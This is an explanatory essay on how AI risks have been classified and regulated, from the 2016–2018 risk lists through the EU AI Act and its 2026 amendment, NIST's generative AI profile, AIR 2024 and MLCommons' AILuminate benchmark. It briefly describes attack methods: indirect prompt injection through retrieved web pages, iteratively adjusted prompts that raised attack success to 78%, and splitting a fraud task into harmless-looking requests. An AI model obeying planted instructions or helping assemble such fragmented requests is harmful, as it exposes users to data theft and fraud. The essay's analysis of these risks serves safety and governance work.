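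This is a good record, though some of the successes were easy to achieve. The report lists 19 types of scenario, many of them broad, without probabilities, and states that they are not definitive forecasts. None of the 19 involves AI helping someone to make a biological weapon, which later became a central concern for AI developers.

The three domains also obscured a harm that had already begun. In late 2017 people started using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. Brundage and colleagues discussed this under political security, as an early sign that the public might stop trusting video, but didn't discuss the harm to the people whose faces were used.

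### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, researchers commonly divided AI risks into accidents, like those on the 2016 list, and misuse, like the attacks in the 2018 report. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division directs attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. They added *structural* risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures around a technology. For example, some historians think Europe's railways contributed to the First World War without malfunctioning or being misused, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

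AI could create similar pressure if it helped one country locate another's nuclear submarines. The second country might then escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if neither side used AI in the fighting. Pressure can also make AI itself less safe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad at a time when their new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

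The three groups overlap, and negligence is especially hard to place. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person puts it between accident and misuse because nobody intends the harm but somebody is to blame. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Structural risk is probably most useful as an extra question to ask about any failure, since a regulator who classifies the Uber crash under one heading may stop looking for other causes.

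### The objection that the lists neglected existing harms

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases and found that the 2016 list left out much of what had gone wrong. In two of the cases, a safety measure existed but people didn't use it properly. US accident investigators blamed the Uber crash on an "inadequate safety culture", and Uber's managers had a way to review how drivers behaved but rarely used it. In the list's terms, the crash looks like unsafe exploration, or a missing supervisor, since the safety driver was looking at a phone. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any time but relied on it too much to be ready.

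They also argued that many side effects don't come from anything an AI system does. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, which led to a privacy lawsuit. Companies collect millions of faces to train facial recognition, and pay workers badly to label disturbing images. The 2016 list covers systems that depart from their designer's good intentions, so it mostly leaves out cases where a company knowingly accepts harm to someone else.

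Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight, IBM's Watson, is less convincing than some of their others. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on Watson, which learned from guidelines and journals because privacy law kept it from using patient records, and which couldn't adapt when a new drug changed treatment. But the centre ended the project before doctors relied on it for patients, and unsuitable data seems to have been at least as much of a problem as the effort of checking its advice.

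In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness, and wrote that research on these topics and on abuse had "both urgency and great promise". They chose to write about accidents because they thought autonomous systems would make accidents more serious, and later cases of reward hacking support that view. Brundage and colleagues likewise chose to write about malicious use partly because, in their view, unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias had received more attention.

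This is a good answer to the charge that the researchers didn't care about existing harms, but not to the criticism that their list explains real accidents poorly, even within its own subject. Better vision software would not have saved the pedestrian in Arizona, because the car had already detected her. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of AI risks.

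## Tiers based on intended use, from 2019 to the amended EU AI Act

The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or search a crowd for a suspect. If it fails to recognize the phone's owner, they have to type a passcode, but if it misidentifies someone in the crowd, police may stop the wrong person. For this reason, governments and their advisers began ranking AI systems by use in 2019. This approach suited the single-purpose software of the time and placed stricter duties on uses where mistakes would do more damage.

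### Canada, Germany and the OECD

Canada's federal government was among the first to put such tiers into force. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers software that makes administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, or helps officials make them. Before using such software, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions include how far a decision affects people's rights, health and income, and how easily someone could reverse it. The answers give a percentage score that sets the impact level.

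| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, its system's raw score is reduced by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where it may make decisions without human involvement. That could be a reasonable trade, but the department that wants the system also answers the assessment questions.

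The Canadian levels still work fairly well for newer AI because they classify decisions, regardless of the software used to make them. A language model that helps to decide benefit claims needs the same assessment as an older scoring program. But the directive doesn't cover a model that officials use only to draft emails, and the government covered such uses in a separate 2023 guide to generative AI.

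In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel advising the federal government, proposed a five-level pyramid for regulating public and private algorithmic systems. Systems with negligible potential for harm would face no special rules. Those on the second level would have transparency duties and checks after launch, and those on the third might also need approval in advance. On the fourth level, regulators could monitor a system continuously through a live connection. The panel wanted governments to fully or partly ban systems on the top level, whose potential for harm it called "untenable". It also urged the EU to regulate algorithmic systems across all sectors. The EU's later pyramid looks similar but has fewer levels and no live connection.

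The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, published in February 2022, describes systems without ranking them. Its users record facts about the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task, which a government can then use to build its own risk assessment. The OECD tried the framework on several real systems, including a credit scorer and GPT-3, and concluded that it worked better for specific applications than for generic systems. GPT-3 had no single economic setting, and the people it affected depended on what OpenAI's customers built with it. The EU AI Act, which was being negotiated at the time, also had trouble classifying generic systems.

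### How the AI Act sorts a system

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) made use-based tiers binding on private companies as well as public bodies. The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, does most of the classification itself.

Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts by checking whether the software counts as AI and what its intended purpose is. Programs that only carry out rules written by people don't count as AI. The provider's instructions and advertising are both evidence of the intended purpose, so a company that markets a program for hiring can't avoid the high-risk classification by disclaiming that use in the manual.

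The provider then has to make sure that the use is legal. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with a few exceptions such as searching for a missing person. This ban doesn't cover unlocking a phone with a face, because the Act's definition of biometric identification excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

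An AI system that the Act permits can be high-risk by either of two routes. Under the product safety route, the European Commission explains, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Software that helps to control a surgical robot would normally meet both conditions.

The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

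- biometrics, such as recognising emotions where the Act doesn't ban it
- critical infrastructure, such as safety controls for a water supply
- education, such as marking exams
- employment, such as sorting CVs
- essential services, such as credit scoring or deciding on benefits
- law enforcement, such as judging how reliable evidence is
- migration and border control, such as examining asylum claims
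- justice and democracy, such as helping a judge to research the law

The hypothetical bank's loan scorer falls under essential services, but its fraud detector doesn't, because the Act makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud. The same team may have built both programs from the same customers' data, and a wrongly frozen account can hurt a customer as much as a refused loan.

Not every system in the eight areas is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim an exemption if its system "does not pose a significant risk of harm". The system must do one of four limited things:

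- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve something a person has finished, such as the wording of a letter
- look for departures from earlier decisions, such as marks that don't fit a teacher's usual pattern
- prepare for a later assessment, for example by translating documents

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that puts CVs into a common format could therefore qualify for the exemption, while one that ranks the candidates could not. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database.

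Transparency duties apply to certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act sets hardly any duties for the remaining systems, such as spam filters and most video games, and the Commission expects most AI to be in this group.

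Real systems have proved hard to sort into these tiers. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft rules. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't tell whether the other 40% were high-risk. Legislators told the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) appeared in May, three months late and still open for comment.

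### General-purpose models and the 2021 draft

The European Commission presented its first version of the Act in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) described the framework as "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". It credited AI with "improving prediction, optimising operations and resource allocation", which is a good description of the AI that most companies then used. The draft mentioned generated content and required labels on deepfakes, but it had no rule for a system without a particular purpose.

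Suppose a start-up built a CV screener on another company's language model. If the developer had declared only that the model generates text, a use not listed in Annex III, the draft would have placed all the high-risk duties on the start-up. Among other things, the start-up would have had to show that the training data were relevant and representative, even though it had never seen the data and had no right to see them.

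If the developer had been responsible for every possible high-risk use, it would have had to assess a text generator before release for marking exams, examining asylum claims, scoring borrowers and everything else on the list. But most of those risks depend on details that only the later user knows, such as who the applicants are and whether anyone checks the result.

Negotiators tried several ways of regulating general-purpose systems. In November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), the member states' first compromise, largely exempted these systems and put the duties on whoever gave them a regulated purpose. The Council's position of December 2022 would instead have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses, with the details to follow later. A provider could have avoided these requirements by ruling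 out all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By June 2023 the European Parliament wanted developers of "foundation models" to have duties whatever the models were used for, including assessing foreseeable risks before release. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected that the law should regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct, partly because they feared the rules would hurt European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

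The December 2023 deal gave general-purpose models their own chapter. All developers of these models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details.

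The start-up with the CV screener still has the high-risk duties, but it can now get information about the model from its developer. The Act also covers the hypothetical bank whose email-drafting model ended up suggesting loan refusals. By changing the purpose to a high-risk one, the bank legally becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody at the bank noticing that the purpose has changed.

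Legislators altered other parts of the draft too:

| Subject | 2021 draft | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI system works towards | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Banned manipulation | Techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour | Techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting it |
| Social scoring | Banned "by public authorities or on their behalf" | Banned for private companies as well |
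| Uses listed in Annex III | "shall also be considered high-risk" | High-risk unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies |
| General-purpose models | No provision | A separate chapter for any model that "displays significant generality" |

The wording on objectives and manipulation makes the law depend less on intent. Under a recital in the final Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. But legislators did not redesign the high-risk tier to reflect this. Annex III still has the same eight areas as in 2021, with some uses added and others removed, and the final text repeats the line about prediction and resource allocation almost word for word.

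The Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains. The negotiators were probably right to separate the two, since neither the developer of a model nor the company using it can manage all the risks alone. They had to write a new chapter to do this because no adjustment to the list of uses would have solved the problem.

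### Updating the lists

The Commission had promised "flexible mechanisms" for keeping the law up to date. The most important is its power to change Annex III by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It could probably add tenant-screening software, since housing is arguably an essential service. It would struggle to add companion chatbots, because they don't fit any of the areas. Adding a new area or a prohibition requires a new law. The Commission can also remove uses, which the 2021 draft did not allow.

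The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power on Annex III. It has had little reason to hurry, because the duties attached to the list don't apply until December 2027. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. Two-thirds of the first period will have passed when the duties start.

The Act also requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change Annex III or the list of prohibitions. On 5 June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, a Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced what the Commission describes as the first report under that provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, a broader review is due by August 2028 and every four years after that, and will consider whether Annex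 III needs new areas. A four-year cycle is slow for this technology. Between the 2021 draft and the final Act, language models went from a specialist product to one that children were using for homework.

### The 2026 amendment

The biggest change so far came through ordinary legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the member states approved it on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

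Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of sixteen months. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start to the availability of technical standards, with the same two dates as the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when they must be ready.

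Legislators also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Parliament and the member states added it to the Commission's proposal after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children around the start of 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December.

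People had been making fake pornography with AI since late 2017, so the law took about nine years to address it. The 2021 draft put deepfakes under its transparency duties, so a fake nude needed only a label. A label helps someone who might mistake a fake video for news, but does very little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her.

The new ban also departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. An app sold for undressing people in photos is illegal, but so is a general image generator if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its provider has no adequate safeguards. Regulators therefore have to assess what the system can do and how well the provider prevents misuse, and a provider can't defend itself by declaring a harmless purpose. This approach is much better suited to general-purpose AI, though people can still dispute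 which safeguards are adequate.

An organisation that uses an image generator breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material. The Act's duties on users don't cover purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would face national criminal law instead.

Otherwise, the tiers stayed in place. Legislators did not change the eight areas of Annex III or the exemption in Article 6(3). The Commission had proposed that providers using the exemption no longer register their systems, but the final regulation keeps registration and only shortens the form. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, says the changes maintain the law's "risk-based approach".

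The amendments also made minor changes to the high-risk class. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery moves mostly to its own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. The regulation also adds a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code, for "emerging AI technologies", mentions agentic AI, but it only describes what an assessor is competent to check and doesn't create a tier for agents.

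Providers of high-risk AI systems could already use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. In another small change, legislators extended this permission to all other AI systems and models. They explained that biased software for assessing permit or licence applications, for example, could restrict people's rights or exclude some groups from public services. The change is sensible, but legislators also conceded by making it that serious discrimination can occur outside the high-risk tier. The new article does not require providers there to look for bias.

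### Whether the amendment only bought time

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only bought itself more time. She had already criticised the Act for regulating too much and placing too many demands on high-risk systems. In her view, a company that would have struggled with the requirements in August 2026 will face nearly the same ones in December 2027.

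Legislators had practical reasons for the delay. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but doesn't define what is appropriate for a CV screener. Technical standards are supposed to specify such details. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but without one it has to persuade the regulator that it meets every requirement. Large companies can pay lawyers to do this, but small ones often can't. Many countries also had not finished setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

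The delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protections for longer, and some may lack them even after it ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit of a model is enough to qualify it. A company that launches a CV screener in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

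Raposo is largely right about the high-risk tier. Legislators kept the same uses and almost the same duties, and did not adapt the tier to systems whose purpose changes from one request to the next. Her description doesn't fit the new ban, which changed what the law covers and how it judges a system. Still, a delay was probably better than starting on time without standards, since companies would have spent heavily on compliance work they might have had to redo.

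How much the extra time helps depends mostly on the European standards bodies. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they had published one standard by October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so a company still can't look up how accurate its CV screener has to be.

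## Lists of harms from language models, 2021 to 2024

The EU's high-risk list mostly sorts systems by the decisions they help to make, such as who gets a loan or a job. But a language model that makes no decisions can still do harm through what it writes, whatever purpose its provider declared. Researchers began to classify what models write in 2021, and standards bodies later did the same.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, distinguished two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes money or opportunities unfairly, as a biased loan scorer does. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a group. If a bank's writing assistant describes Muslim customers as likely fraudsters in a draft email, no one has been denied a loan, so a reviewer who checks only loan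 decisions will miss the problem.

### Six areas and 21 risks

Weidinger and colleagues grouped 21 risks into six areas and gave a cause for each area.

| Area | Cause | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups |
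| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous information that it saw in training or can infer | Leaking private information; correctly inferring it; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model treats false or poor information as probable | False or misleading statements; material harm, for example from bad medical advice; leading users into unethical or illegal acts |
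| Malicious uses | People set out to do harm with the model | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and impersonation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the model | Overreliance on a system that seems human; exploiting trust to obtain private information; stereotypes in the product's persona, such as a "female" assistant |
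| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used products benefit some groups more than others | Environmental costs; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access |

Harms in the first area can occur even when a model works as intended. Developers train a language model to predict text accurately, so a model that does this well also reproduces the prejudices in the text. In one experiment that Weidinger and colleagues cite, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Knowing the cause of a harm helps developers find a remedy. To reduce privacy harms, for example, they can remove private data before training, though limiting who can use the model may also help.

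"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". A risk was observed if there was already evidence of it, as with stereotyping, and anticipated if nobody had yet shown that it happened in the real world. PwC's entry on rogue AI would have been more useful with such a label. But the labels go out of date faster than the categories. The team finished its work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and called the result "a snapshot in time".

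The report also left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, on models that combine language with vision or robotics, or on specific applications. This kept the list close to the evidence but excluded most of what AI agents would later do. The "conversational agents" in the report are chatbots.

Other researchers adopted the list widely. *The AI risk repository* used a later version as its starting point for sorting risks by kind, partly because the list was among the most cited and its authors had updated it over several publications. That version kept the six areas but renamed two.

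### NIST's twelve risks

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security and fairness. The functions and qualities apply to loan-scoring systems as well as chatbots.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, supplements the 2023 framework with the same main title. It adds twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The last column below compares these risks with the detailed headings of the 2023 framework.

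| Risk | What it covers | Heading in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents confidently | No |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm | No |
| Data privacy | Leaking, inferring or misusing personal data | Yes |
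| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Yes |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Unequal treatment; outputs that are too alike | Bias only |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance, emotional attachment or needless distrust | Partly, under human oversight |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale | No |
| Information security | Easier hacking; attacks on the AI itself | Mainly attacks on the AI |
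| Intellectual property | Copying protected work; exposing trade secrets | Partly, under third-party rights |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material; intimate images without consent | No |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from poorly vetted suppliers | Yes |

All five risks that had no heading in the 2023 framework concern what a model produces, and a program that returns only a credit score can't produce any of it. On intellectual property, the framework already covered infringement of other people's rights, but the profile adds the risk that a model will reproduce a protected work in its answer.

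Confabulation needed its own entry because older checks, such as the bank regulators' outcomes analysis, can't easily catch a false sentence. According to NIST, models confabulate because they generate text that resembles their training data. A model can also invent a citation or a chain of reasoning to support a false answer, so asking for an explanation may make a user more confident in the error.

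NIST limited the profile to risks with some existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. It did not apply this limit very strictly. It included weapons information even though the studies it cites on biological weapons found that the models of the time gave minimal help beyond a search engine. This was sensible, because the choice of what to test should not depend on evidence of a successful attack.

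NIST gave no such early warning about AI agents. It uses the phrase "autonomous agents" once, in a long list of security threats. It treats plugins, which connect a model to other software, as third-party components for a company to document. Its recommendations on weapons include monitoring which tools and data AI systems can access.

The profile's most useful passage for agents covers *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, and the application follows them. Researchers had already used this method to steal data and run malicious code. A company that acted on the security entry would have had some protection when it adopted agents. The profile contains much less about agents that misunderstand an honest instruction and delete the wrong files.

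### 314 risks from 24 policies

AI companies had also been writing their own lists, as rules about what customers may not do with their models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combines 16 such policies from nine developers with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. Its researchers read every line themselves rather than using language models, which might have invented risks. They arranged the results in four levels of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, from top to bottom.

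OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's rules for its Gemma models banned unlicensed practice in those fields and in accounting. The researchers put both rules under "advice in heavily regulated industries", one of the 45 third-level categories, and listed accounting as a separate risk at the lowest level.

The researchers counted privacy risks by combining each kind of violation with each kind of data, such as health or location records, which gave 72 entries. They counted discrimination the same way and got 60. These two subjects make up 42% of the 314 entries, so the 45 broader categories are probably a better guide to how many different dangers the policies covered.

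The researchers divided the company policies into 13 sets, and all 13 covered harassment and privacy. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, explicitly covered non-consensual nudity. About a year and a half later, Grok users produced sexualised images in large numbers. No company covered the disempowerment of workers, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did.

"Autonomous unsafe operation of systems" has its own category in AIR 2024, but only six of the 13 sets discussed it explicitly, while more than ten covered each of the three main kinds of computer security risk. The category is also narrower than it sounds, because it comes from rules for customers. A developer can forbid a customer to let a model run a dangerous machine unsupervised, but that rule is of little use if the model exceeds its instructions on a permitted task.

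### How a category becomes a score

To use a list for testing, someone has to turn its categories into questions and decide which answers count as failures. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) did this for AIR 2024. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, wrote its own hazard list for testing. Version 0.5, from April 2024, listed 13 hazards but included tests for only seven. In version 1.0, released that December, elections were placed under a broader category, and all 12 remaining hazards had tests.

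*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes this second version. Five of its hazards can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm (including suicide) and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five usually don't: non-violent crime, hate, defamation, privacy breaches and intellectual property infringement. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so testers can leave them out where they don't apply.

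The specialised advice category forbids giving advice about health, law, money or elections without a disclaimer. An answer normally passes if it warns that the advice may be unreliable and tells the user to consult a professional.

The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't prepare their models for them. Some imitate a naive user, who might simply ask whether it is safe to take two medicines together. Others imitate someone who knows a little about AI safety and adds a pretext, such as being a researcher.

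A group of language models then judges each answer. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that three people had labelled, with the majority deciding. Each judge assigns probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe", and MLCommons measures its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p·log p

A judge that assigns 99% probability to one of two verdicts has an entropy of about 0.06, using natural logarithms, and one that is evenly split has 0.69. Low-entropy judgments are more likely to be right. MLCommons can make the judges stricter or more lenient by adjusting a threshold on entropy.

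The score S is the percentage of answers that break the rules. If 30 of the 1,000 answers on specialised advice fail, S is 3%. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

S\* = S / S_ref

If the reference scores 4%, S\* is 0.75, and the model's grade for this hazard is "Good".

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S\* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S\* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
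| Fair | S\* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S\* is 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The standard therefore rises automatically as small open models improve. If the reference fell to 1.5%, the same model would drop to "Fair" even if its answers stayed the same. This keeps the test demanding, but people can't directly compare grades from different years.

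The test is also narrower than the original concern of Weidinger and colleagues, who worried that bad medical or legal information would hurt people. Ghosh and colleagues tell raters not to judge accuracy at all, so an answer about the two medicines passes if it has a disclaimer and fails if it doesn't, whether or not it is correct. Disclaimers are much easier to check than medical facts, but a good grade shows only that a model is cautious.

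The overall grade is similarly weak because it pools all the answers and each hazard has the same number of prompts, so a missing disclaimer on tax advice counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. The separate grades for each hazard are more useful to a buyer, but even these are rough, since the judges often mark safe answers as unsafe and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

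The fixed prompts also do not represent what a determined attacker would try. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval repeatedly adjusted prompts in response to a model's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

### Harmless messages, harmful results

Lists of harmful content work best when a single answer causes the harm. If a chatbot explains how to build a bomb or falsely accuses a living person of a crime, a rater can usually recognise the problem by reading the answer.

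Some harms appear only across many answers. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy stories and always makes the villain a man. A hundred such stories show a stereotype, even though no single one is objectionable. MLCommons judged one answer at a time and left bias out of version 1.0, although discrimination came first on the 2021 list. A group working with MLCommons has since tried a better method, comparing answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender.

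A user can also divide a harmful task into harmless parts. MLCommons lets models share common knowledge but counts it as a violation if they combine it into a plan for a crime. A fraudster could ask for a polite letter from a bank, then for common worries among older customers, then for a script for a reassuring phone call. Each answer would probably pass if the fraudster gave no hint of the purpose, and he or she could combine the answers without help.

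With agents, the harm may come from what the system does rather than from its text. Suppose the hypothetical bank lets an agent handle customer requests by email. A thief writes in a customer's name to change an address, and a day later asks for a new card. The agent replies, "I have updated your address," and then, "Your new card is on its way." The bank has now posted a customer's card to a thief, but both messages are polite and true, and neither falls under any of the twelve hazards.

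Adding a thirteenth hazard wouldn't solve this, because the list would still classify messages, while the harm depends on what the agent did, in what order, and whether anyone checked the customer's identity. To test for it, the bank would have to give the agent simulated accounts and look at what had happened to them afterwards. The bank should still use the content list to check the agent's emails for insults and false claims.

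### Revisions since 2025

NIST wrote its profile under President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. The profile itself was unchanged as of early 2026, according to an online reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, and NIST had not announced an extension for agents.

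Companies still use *NIST AI 600-1*. Leung (2026), in an article of the same name, advises financial firms to start with confabulation, bias and suppliers, and warns that they remain responsible for testing a model they buy. The original framework already had headings for privacy, bias and security, so Leung overstates the case in writing that it was never designed for any of the twelve risks.

AIR 2024 is based on company and government policies that keep changing. It notes that OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its prohibited uses between 2023 and 2024, and Biden's order was one of its government sources. Its researchers planned to update the taxonomy, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues were still matching their own categories to the 2024 edition in July 2026. Their category for leaks of personal data had an exact match in AIR 2024 and in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and a close match in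 NIST's profile. The lists agree well on familiar content risks like this one.

MLCommons planned to add longer conversations, more languages and images to its tests. Longer conversations would help with tasks that a user splits into parts within one chat, but testing the bank's email agent would also require accounts for it to act on.

IBM built its *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) because its older tools for checking fairness, privacy and explanations did not cover the new risks of generative models. The atlas sorts risks into four groups: those from a model's input, operation and output, and non-technical risks. It links each risk to related entries in other schemes, but linked entries don't always match. For example, it links "hallucination" both to NIST's "confabulation" and to "overreliance" in a list from the security group OWASP. Overreliance is a person's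 misplaced trust rather than a model's error, so a company needs different measures for it than for confabulation.

In that March 2025 paper, Bagehorn and colleagues discuss agents mainly as a way to automate compliance work, such as finding relevant risks and monitoring systems. The technical risk groups run from a model's input to its output, with no obvious place for a mistake that builds up over several actions. IBM has since added a separate group of agentic risks to the online atlas.

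## Training compute as a dividing line, 2023 to 2026

MLCommons can grade a language model's answers only after somebody has built the model. In 2023, lawmakers in Washington and Brussels wanted to identify the most powerful models earlier than that. They settled on training compute rather than intended purpose, because general-purpose models don't have a single purpose. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and at the time the models trained with the most compute were also, broadly, the most capable.

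*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds practical reasons for regulators to use compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the operations inside them can be counted, unlike the skill of a research team. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

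### The lines in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Developers training a model above it had to tell the federal government about their plans and safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute yet. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at a level GPT-4 had already passed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the EU threshold at tens of millions of euros.

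| Rule | Line | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Lower line of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
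| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Same revenue condition | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

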